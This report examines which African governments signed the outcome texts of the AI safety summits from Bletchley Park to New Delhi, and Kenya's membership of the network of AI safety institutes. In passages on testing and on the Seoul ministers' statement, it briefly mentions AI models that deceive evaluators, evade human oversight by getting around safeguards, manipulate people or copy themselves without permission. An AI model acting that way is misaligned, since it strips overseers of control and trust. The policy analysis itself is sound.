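# African participation in frontier AI safety summits and the network of AI safety institutes

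## What are the AI safety summits and the network of safety institutes?

The AI safety summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and, increasingly, the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, grew out of these meetings. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Kenya is the only African member.

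Attending a summit, signing its declaration and joining the Network are separate acts. A government can send a minister to a summit without signing the declaration, or sign it without joining the Network. Kenya joined the Network without having signed its founding text, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany and Italy signed that text, but *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, does not list either country among the first members.

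### Frontier AI and two kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, translate a letter and answer a medical question. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary by 2026. Participants at the first summit found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

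Those worries concern model risk, which is harm that comes from what a model can do. A model that can help someone prepare a biological attack is dangerous more or less wherever it runs. Deployment risk is harm that comes from how and where people use a system. For example, a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans might do little damage in a country where most workers have payslips and bank records.

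The distinction matters a good deal to African writers on the subject. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm in another country, because the institutions and people around it have changed even though the model hasn't. (Liz Orembo works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy.)

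The line between the two isn't sharp, though. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel's report that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". That error reflects both a weak model and a system used in the wrong place. It also shows that some deployment risks can be tested for, because a tester could have caught it beforehand by including the language in the test. According to Orembo, testers of frontier models seldom do this.

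### From safety to action to impact

| Date | Official name and place | Host | Main outcome documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration and its annex; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
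| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

The Bletchley Park summit was comparatively small, with about 150 representatives. On the first day, the countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the need to cooperate on frontier AI safety. On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, none of them African, along with executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They backed a plan for governments to test the next generation of models before release. The UK also presented the first AI safety institute and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science.

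The Bletchley summit was mainly about frontier AI, but participants also discussed present-day harms. They talked about elections, biased data, and developing countries that will feel AI's effects despite having little access to the technology needed to build it. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI with innovators and institutions across Africa.

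By the Seoul summit six months later, the theme had begun to widen. The leaders' session, co-chaired by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, was titled "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the leaders who agreed to the declaration represented the same ten countries and the European Union as in the testing session at Bletchley. The ministers' session the next day was much broader. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Safety was still central at that session, and the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI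 risks* (2024) highlighted joint work on thresholds, the points at which a risk such as help with chemical or biological weapons becomes severe.

The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its name, and the Paris summit added "action". The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the Paris summit, also no longer put safety first. The first of its six priorities is wider access to AI, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second. A short paragraph on trust and safety commends the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. The new material covers energy use, jobs and a platform for public-interest AI.

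India's five-day summit, the first of the series in the Global South, went further in the same direction. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) describes a week with plenty of investment but few binding commitments, and some policymakers told her that Paris had started the turn from governance to commerce. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security more urgently than ever in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

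In New Delhi, AI companies voluntarily promised to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. This addresses the kind of deployment risk Orembo has in mind. The record on safety is therefore somewhat mixed, since model risk received less attention in the official texts while one deployment risk received more.

Model risk has since been discussed outside the summit series. On 9 November 2026 President Macron gathered about fifty participants at a meeting that ended with a "Paris Call" on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the Call's backers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the Network's work, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Sierra Leone's leadership attended, but the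 article does not list which governments signed, so it does not show whether Sierra Leone did.

### The next summit: Geneva, June 2027

President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland announced in New Delhi that his country would host the 2027 summit, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. None of the six countries that have hosted or been named as hosts since 2023 is African.

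The summit's dates were announced in July 2026. It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, back-to-back with AI for Good, the yearly conference of the UN's telecommunication agency, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). In August the Swiss government chose the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to steer the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around six million Swiss francs and adds that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. Safety features in one of the summit's two priorities, which are prosperity for all and trustworthy, safe use, and so is more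 prominent than it was in New Delhi, at least on paper.

By early December the organisers had moved on to warm-up events. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a "Road to Geneva" series open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) advertised one approved event, on middle powers' dependence on American and Chinese AI, for 10 November near Lausanne. Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* (2026) reports that Indian and Swiss officials and researchers held a roundtable on public AI infrastructure in Bengaluru on 1 December.

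It was much less clear what governments will be asked to sign. In August the Federal Council spoke of partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that would outlast the event, but did not mention a declaration. In late November Andrey (2026), a Swiss member of parliament, warned in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* against a summit that ends with nothing but a nice group photo.

### What a safety institute does

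An AI safety institute gives a government its own technical staff for advanced AI, so it doesn't have to rely on companies' claims. According to CSIS, these institutes research how models behave, test particular models, and give guidance to companies and public bodies, and each job informs the others. Some members of the Network have an institute by that name, while others take part through an office with a similar mandate, such as the European Union's AI Office.

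An institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, because until then the model runs only on computers the developer controls. In practice, the institute and the company negotiate an agreement on early access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2024 that his company was working on one with the US institute for its next model. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director at the time, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests.

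Once they have access, the testers look for dangerous abilities. According to Orembo, they usually ask whether the model can help with biological or chemical weapons or enable a cyberattack, and whether it deceives its evaluators or acts on its own in unsafe ways. These are all questions about model risk. Testing whether the same model gives sound medical advice in a little-used language would be a different exercise and would need different experts.

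CSIS compares the institutes with the US agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the institutes seem more capable than they are, because they can't buy an unreleased model to test the way anyone with the money can buy a car.

Access rests on goodwill partly because governments set these bodies up quickly, as centres of expertise and not as regulators. The US institute had a weak legal basis, and in October 2024 AI companies wrote to Congress asking it to authorise the institute by law. Another reason is that almost all the developers of the largest models are American, as CSIS notes, so an institute in another country has little power over them unless that country's law covers companies that sell there. The European Union has gone furthest in adopting such law. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful models,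 and the AI Office had the task of drawing up codes of practice on how companies assess and report serious risks.

Several participants at Bletchley said that voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. Three years later, developers at Macron's meeting were still making voluntary commitments, in this case to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems.

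### What a signature commits a government to

An outcome document is a declaration or statement that governments publish at the end of a summit or session, with a list of its supporters. Signing one places almost no legal obligation on a government. Nolan calls the New Delhi Declaration "nonbinding", and the other outcome documents are also nonbinding.

The summit statements create no legal duties, and their wording reflects this. In the UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "affirm" that AI should be safe, and the ministers at Seoul "affirm the need for" collaboration. The Bletchley testing session produced a firmer promise, to develop state-led evaluation, but it applied to each country "depending on their circumstances", which allows a country to do nothing. A state that ratifies a treaty, by contrast, takes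 on legal duties. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI at the time of Bletchley, and the UK and other governments welcomed that work as a separate matter.

The first list of signatories from the Paris summit shows how informal these summit statements are. It lists Estonia twice and includes, alongside governments, the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumer organisation, none of which could be party to a treaty between states.

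Still, signing puts a government's position on record, and its citizens can quote it back to the government. The summits also sometimes lead to more substantial work. Countries that took part at Bletchley could send representatives to the panel advising Yoshua Bengio on his scientific report, and the leaders' statement of intent at Seoul led to a working network of safety institutes within six months.

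### The African Union, its Commission and Smart Africa

The African Union is the continent's main intergovernmental organisation, with 55 member states. The African Union Commission, in Addis Ababa, is its secretariat and executive arm. It prepares policy, carries out decisions and represents the Union abroad. The Commission's signature on a document does not mean that all 55 governments have signed. On the first Paris list, the European Commission's entry includes the words "and the 27 member states", but the African Union Commission's entry has no such addition, and the African states that signed did so under their own names.

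Smart Africa is a separate alliance of about 40 African states and private partners that works on digital policy from Kigali. It initiated the Africa AI Council, a continental advisory body that was endorsed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Smart Africa's member states also belong to the African Union, so a single government may take part in two continental AI efforts run by different secretariats in different capitals.

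## Which African governments took part at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Only three of the African Union's 55 member states, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The same three endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024. No African state is listed as a participant in the smaller leaders' session at either summit.

| Date | Outcome document | Governments named | African states among them |
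|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| 2 November 2023 | Safety-testing statement, Bletchley Park | 10 countries and the EU | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | None |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

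### Three signatures at Bletchley Park

The countries behind the Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to write national policies in light of it, though these policies could differ between countries. In the text published by the UK Government, they also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their own AI capacity.

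The governments that attended the Bletchley summit and those that signed its Declaration were almost the same. The names at the foot of the Declaration are those of the countries represented, and the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) uses "agree", "endorsing" and "signed" interchangeably. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that all 28 governments in attendance had signed. New Zealand may be an exception. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list from the day before the summit, includes it among the confirmed attendees, but the country joined the Declaration only in October 2024.

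James (2023) reported for Reuters that South Africa did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. It was probably not invited to the summit. The UK later set up an advisory panel with seats for the 30 nations it had invited to Bletchley, and the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, last updated in July 2025, lists them all. The only African countries on the list are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The list is not a copy of the signatories, because it includes Mexico, which did not sign.

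The African Union Commission was also missing from the UK's list of attendees, although the European Commission was on it. The UK expected the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, to attend, but listed it under academia and civil society. The list also included Rise Networks, a Nigerian organisation that later published its impressions of the event in *Guardrails, Sandboxes, and AI Safety*.

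### Who spoke for the three governments

Nigeria sent Bosun Tijani, its Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (2023). Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for ICT and innovation, appears with him in a summit photograph in Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*.

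Kenya's participation is less certain. Eliud Owalo, then the Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, supplied a statement for a UK press release that week, but his office could have sent it without him travelling to Bletchley.

In a speech quoted in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities* (Quenum, 2023), Tijani called AI a historic opportunity to spread knowledge for development and said governments had to keep AI development safe, ethical and inclusive. *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (UK Government, 2023), the release that announced the £80 million programme for Africa, quotes Ingabire and Owalo. Ingabire argued that Africa had lagged in earlier technological revolutions because it produced too little locally. She wanted Rwanda to become a "proof of concept hub" where Africans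 build for their own continent. Owalo expected the partnership to improve preparedness for AI's risks and to keep developing countries from falling behind.

None of these remarks touches on biological weapons or loss of control. It would be unfair to make much of this, because the ministers quoted in the release were commenting on development funding, and Quenum and Condia printed only a few sentences of Tijani's speech.

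The programme was partly about governance. The UK, which contributed £38 million of the total, aimed to help at least ten countries write rules for responsible and safe AI, create or expand at least eight research labs at African universities, and make at least five African countries influential in the global debate on AI. None of its listed aims concerned testing frontier models.

The three governments were at different stages of domestic AI policy. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and earmarked about $76.5 million for its first five years, Condia reported. Nigeria and Kenya had no national strategy yet. Nigeria had just launched grants for 45 startups and researchers, and Kenya was relying on older laws such as its Data Protection Act of 2019.

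### The testing session on 2 November

Some press coverage confused the events of the summit's two days. Katusiime wrote in *Africa snubbed at global AI safety summit*, an article in a Ugandan news magazine, that the governments behind the Declaration would be able to test companies' models before release. But the Declaration gave Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda no access to any models. The testing plan came a day later, from the smaller group of leaders and ten AI companies. Katusiime also wrote that the organisers had invited no African leaders or technology firms. This was roughly true of the second day's testing session, but the organisers had invited three African governments and at least one African organisation to the summit.

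The participants in that session recognised the importance of bringing together "governments and actors developing AI within their countries". This reads like a rule for admitting governments if companies are building frontier AI on their territory. If that was the rule, it would be enough to explain why Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were absent.

The guest list doesn't fit this rule, however. Eight of the ten companies were American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner, and Mistral AI, which is French. Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea therefore attended without a developer of their own, and only the United States, the United Kingdom and France had one at the session.

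Three of those seven also had companies on the summit's attendee list that build language models. Canada had Cohere, Germany had Aleph Alpha and South Korea had Naver. But China had Alibaba and Tencent there, and the United Arab Emirates had its Technology Innovation Institute, and neither government took part in the testing statement.

The participants may have used the phrase loosely, to mean any country where someone develops AI of any kind. That would include Australia, Italy and Singapore, as well as Rwanda, which the AI company InstaDeep had recently chosen for its African research hub, according to Condia.

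Two other phrases describe the participants better. In its summary as chair, the UK Government wrote that the countries and companies had agreed the plan "in recognition of their existing close partnership". The participants spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". All the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part, along with the European Union, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. These were the United States, Britain and their partners, and most of them had no frontier developer taking part.

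An African president could have taken part in the second day at Bletchley without travelling there. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that Lee would join virtually on 2 November at Rishi Sunak's invitation.

Under the testing plan, the participants intended to share results, where they could do so safely, with countries outside the session where a model would be deployed. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda might therefore receive results, but they would have no say in what the tests covered. The participants also left governments responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, which is hard to do without access to the models.

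The UK Government text ends with a promise to "look to support" testing capacity in developing countries, "as appropriate". The participants named no country, sum of money or date.

### The leaders' texts at Seoul

Six months later, South Korea and the United Kingdom again held separate meetings for leaders and ministers. China Daily reported that the leaders met by video on 21 May 2024 and the ministers met in person the next day. The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the same governments as the Bletchley testing session. In its annex, the Statement of Intent, the leaders said they were following on from that session.

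The wording about a research network changed between Bletchley and Seoul. At Bletchley, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the other signatories called for an "internationally inclusive" network. In the UK Government text of the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders described a network "among key partners". They expected to share information about models' capabilities and risks, track safety incidents, and exchange tests or write them together.

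### What the ministers agreed about severe risks

The same three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were on the ministers' lists at Bletchley and Seoul. Brazil, China and Ireland left the list after Bletchley, and Mexico and New Zealand joined it at Seoul.

In their AI Seoul Summit text, the ministers discussed model risk in some detail, as well as development and inclusion. They recognised two ways in which a frontier model could pose a severe risk.

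One is that the model might "meaningfully assist" people who don't work for a state, such as terrorists, in developing, producing, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" matters because a model that only repeats what is in any chemistry textbook adds little to the danger.

The other is that the model might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers were concerned with a model's "propensity" to do these things as well as its capability. A tester therefore has to find out whether the model tends to deceive people in practice, as well as whether it could if told to.

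The ministers planned to set thresholds based on these worries. For each one, governments would have to define a dangerous capability, find a way to measure it, and decide at what level the risk would be severe if the developer took no precautions. A model above that level would need safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down. The UK Government presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers didn't set any at Seoul, but hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

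The ministers accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of models developed in their own jurisdictions, which means substantial work for the United States and almost none for Rwanda. They also accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their jurisdictions, which applies to any country where people can use a chatbot.

The ministers also included the context in which people use a model among the possible criteria for judging its risk, and recognised the need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. Orembo complains that testers seldom cover African languages. An African government that wants them to cover its languages can cite this text, which the United States and the United Kingdom both backed.

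### Who was in the room at Seoul

Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* counted 19 countries at the ministers' session, though the ministers' statement opens with "We, the Ministers of" and lists 27, as if all of them had sent somebody. The newspaper named 17 participants, including the European Union, and Rwanda was the only African state among them.

Twelve signatories, including Kenya, Nigeria, the United States and France, are missing from the newspaper's list. The list falls two or three names short of the paper's own count of 19, so Kenya or Nigeria could have been there. If that count is right, at least nine signatories backed the statement without sending anyone to the session. China took part in person, according to the UK Government, but did not sign.

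So Rwanda both attended and signed at Seoul. Kenya and Nigeria certainly signed, but one newspaper's partial list can't settle whether they attended.

### Seats on the scientific report's advisory panel

The three governments also got something more lasting out of Bletchley, which was a seat each on the Expert Advisory Panel of Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report. In July 2025 the African members were:

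- **Kenya:** Mary Kerema, Deputy Director ICT at the Ministry of Information, Communications, and Digital Economy
- **Nigeria:** Olubunmi Ajala, technical adviser to the Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy
- **Rwanda:** Crystal Rugege, managing director of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone at that point.

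Panel members advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings in their own countries. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the panel then reviews a consolidated draft alongside senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the text. A Kenyan nominee could point out that a passage gets conditions in Kenya wrong, but could not make the writers change it. A government with a nominee on the panel does not necessarily endorse the report.

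Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda kept their seats on the panel for the 2026 edition of the report. The panel shrank from 30 countries to 29 because the United States was no longer on it. The published report lists the panel by country, so it doesn't show whether Kerema, Ajala and Rugege were still the nominees.

The report had also narrowed since 2025, when it covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the United Nations' scientific panel. It still covered unreliable systems and effects on jobs, but without bias and privacy it dealt less with deployment risk, so the African members had less room to raise that risk.

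A few African organisations commented on the 2026 edition from outside the panel. They included the African Centre for Technology Studies, a think tank in Nairobi, and two companies, Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya. None of the more than 30 people who wrote the report gave an African institution as their affiliation.

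## Which African governments signed at Paris and New Delhi?

Seven African states signed the Paris statement in February 2025, and twelve signed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. Fifteen African states have signed at at least one of the four summits, but only Kenya and Rwanda have signed at all four. Most of the newcomers have signed only texts that barely address frontier risks.

### Seven signatures at Paris

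Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa signed the Paris statement, as did the African Union Commission. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa had not signed at any earlier summit. At the Paris summit, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the African Union's outgoing commissioner for infrastructure and energy, restated the Union's commitment to AI that serves inclusive development, according to the Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025).

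Three versions of the list of signatories differ slightly, but all include the same seven African states. The first, on the Élysée's letterhead, numbers 58 countries but repeats Estonia, so it has only 57. The version from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58. It also leaves out the companies, universities and campaign groups, so its only signatories other than countries are the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French translation, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), matches the Canadian version.

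Some governments may have joined late. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée had left that possibility open. A day after the summit, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave the higher figure of 61 and attributed it to the French presidency. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) also counted 61 countries, plus the two unions' bodies. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, which matches none of these lists.

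Neither AL24 News nor Climate Action names the three extra countries, so seven African signatures is a minimum. The African share of the 61 signatories would be 11 per cent if none of the three were African and 16 per cent if all were. Supporters of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a separate initiative that the statement mentions in its first paragraph, don't count as signatories.

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The UK, which had hosted the first summit, considered the statement too weak. A UK spokesperson said it lacked practical detail on global governance, and the government also thought it did too little about national security. The US seems to have had the opposite concern, since Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation.

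### Twelve signatures in New Delhi

Indian officials announced the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact on Saturday 21 February 2026. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by the following Tuesday, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists one more country, for a total of 90, plus the European Union and IFAD, a United Nations fund for agriculture in poor countries.

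Twelve of the 90 signatories are African: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. At least eleven must have signed by the day of the announcement, because three of the four later additions are not African.

Djibouti, Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission signed at Paris but are missing from the New Delhi list. Nigeria is the most surprising omission because it had signed at all three earlier summits. The ministry's list doesn't show whether any of them attended the New Delhi summit or why their names are missing.

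They could have attended without signing. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part, so even if every signatory attended, about 28 countries took part without signing. A government might also not have attended, or not have got approval from its own ministries in time. They may also have objected to the content, but Nigeria and South Africa had accepted a broader statement at Paris, and the New Delhi text would not have obliged them to do anything.

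Hardly any international organisations signed in New Delhi, so the Commission's absence is not unusual. The United Nations, UNESCO and the OECD were all on the first Paris list, but none of them is on the Indian one.

South Africa did support a different New Delhi Declaration, which the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes South Africa, adopted at a summit in the same city in September 2026. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) carried the South African government news agency's report of it. That declaration came out of a separate diplomatic process, and supporting it does not amount to signing the AI declaration.

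### The African share of the lists

A dash in this table means only that a country is not on the list, whatever the reason. The Seoul column refers to the ministers' statement.

| State | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Rwanda | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Nigeria | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |
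| Morocco | – | – | Signed | Signed |
| Senegal | – | – | Signed | Signed |
| Djibouti | – | – | Signed | – |
| South Africa | – | – | Signed | – |
| Botswana | – | – | – | Signed |
| Egypt | – | – | – | Signed |
| Ethiopia | – | – | – | Signed |
| Gambia | – | – | – | Signed |
| Mauritius | – | – | – | Signed |
| Mozambique | – | – | – | Signed |
| Seychelles | – | – | – | Signed |
| Tanzania | – | – | – | Signed |
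| **African states among all countries listed** | 3 of 28 | 3 of 27 | 7 of 58 | 12 of 90 |
| **African share** | 11% | 11% | 12% | 13% |

Africa has 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 28 per cent. If African governments had signed in proportion to that share, about 16 would have been on the Paris list and 25 on the New Delhi list. In New Delhi, 22 per cent of African UN members signed, compared with 56 per cent of members from the rest of the world.

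The number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley to twelve at New Delhi, mostly because more countries signed overall. If the African share had stayed the same as at Bletchley, nine or ten of the 90 countries that signed at New Delhi would have been African. The larger African share therefore accounts for only two or three of the nine additional signatures.

Even that small rise depends on counting the European Union's 27 member states, all of which signed at both Paris and New Delhi. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour of endorsing the Paris text by 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Without those 27 countries, the African share of signatories fell from 23 per cent at Paris (7 of 31) to 19 per cent in New Delhi (12 of 63).

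The signatures are also unevenly spread across the continent. No Central African state, such as Cameroon or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has signed at any of the summits. In West Africa, only Gambia, Nigeria and Senegal have.

The host country may influence who signs. French is an official or widely used language in three of the four African countries that first signed at Paris, and four of the eight that first signed at New Delhi are island or coastal states on the Indian Ocean. But with numbers this small, these patterns could easily be due to chance.

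### What the signatories agreed about severe risks

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed texts at Bletchley and Seoul about catastrophic harm, weapons and models that evade human control. The Paris and New Delhi texts are quite different, so the signatures in the table do not all mean the same thing.

The Paris statement does not use the word "frontier". The signatories praised the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing one specific risk, to "information integrity", which covers problems such as convincing fakes and false news. The statement, like earlier summits, covered only civilian AI.

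The Paris statement contains nothing on thresholds for severe risk, although the Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals by then. It also omits the network of safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed it even though they had backed the thresholds and advised on the report. Governments may well have continued this work elsewhere.

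The New Delhi Declaration has even less about risk. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". One of its seven pillars, "Secure and Trusted AI", takes up two short paragraphs. In them, the signatories agreed that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better. They also recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

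Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It argues that India had not abandoned the concerns of the earlier summits, since a full pillar covers secure and trustworthy AI, but had put them behind the question of who gets to participate in AI at all. This is a fair account of India's priorities, but it is generous about the earlier concerns, because the pillar doesn't identify any dangers for governments to prepare for.

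Deployment risk partly took the place of model risk at Paris, where the signatories called for a "global reflection" that would include human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. But none of these is in the New Delhi Declaration. In a separate set of commitments at New Delhi, AI companies promised to test models in more languages.

Of the 15 African states in the table, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have signed a summit text that describes severe frontier risks. Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa have signed a text that praises the summits where other governments signed such descriptions. The eight that first signed in New Delhi have signed neither kind of text. This isn't evidence that they are indifferent to the subject, because a government can only sign the text it is offered, and the UK invited just three African governments to Bletchley.

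India probably attracted a broader range of signatories by making its declaration less specific. Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all signed it, and they would struggle to agree on much detail. The declaration leaves out the Paris statement's warning against market concentration and its commitment to launch a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI under the United Nations.

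Their removal may have made it easier for the United States to sign. Nolan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech in New Delhi. African governments had more to lose from the first omission, since 54 of them already have a seat at the United Nations.

### What the signatories offered on access, skills and capacity

Hindustan Times credits the New Delhi summit with being the first to put practical barriers such as the cost of computing power, poor internet and a lack of trained workers at the centre of AI governance, but the Paris summit had partly done so a year earlier. Its signatories put access first and stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity.

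Nine governments also founded a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", and three of them were African: Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The founders planned technical assistance and training in areas such as data, computing power, model development and auditing, the last of which is closest to the work of a safety institute.

The same nine governments and Switzerland backed Current AI, a foundation for public datasets and open tools. The French government announced it during the summit with a $400 million endowment. African governments made up a third of the platform's founders, a larger share than they had of the signatures at any summit.

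In the Paris statement, signatories acknowledged the African Union's continental AI strategy alongside the work of the OECD, the European Union and the G7, and looked forward to the summit in Kigali. The New Delhi Declaration contains no reference to Africa or any African body.

What it has instead is a set of products, at least one for each pillar:

- **Access to resources:** a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation.
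- **Growth and social good:** a Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can find successful uses of AI to copy and expand.
- **Security and trust:** a Trusted AI Commons of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice.
- **Science:** an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which would share research capacity. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the network of safety institutes.
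- **Social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging knowledge about how to extend AI's benefits to more people.
- **Skills:** principles for retraining workers and a playbook on developing an AI workforce.
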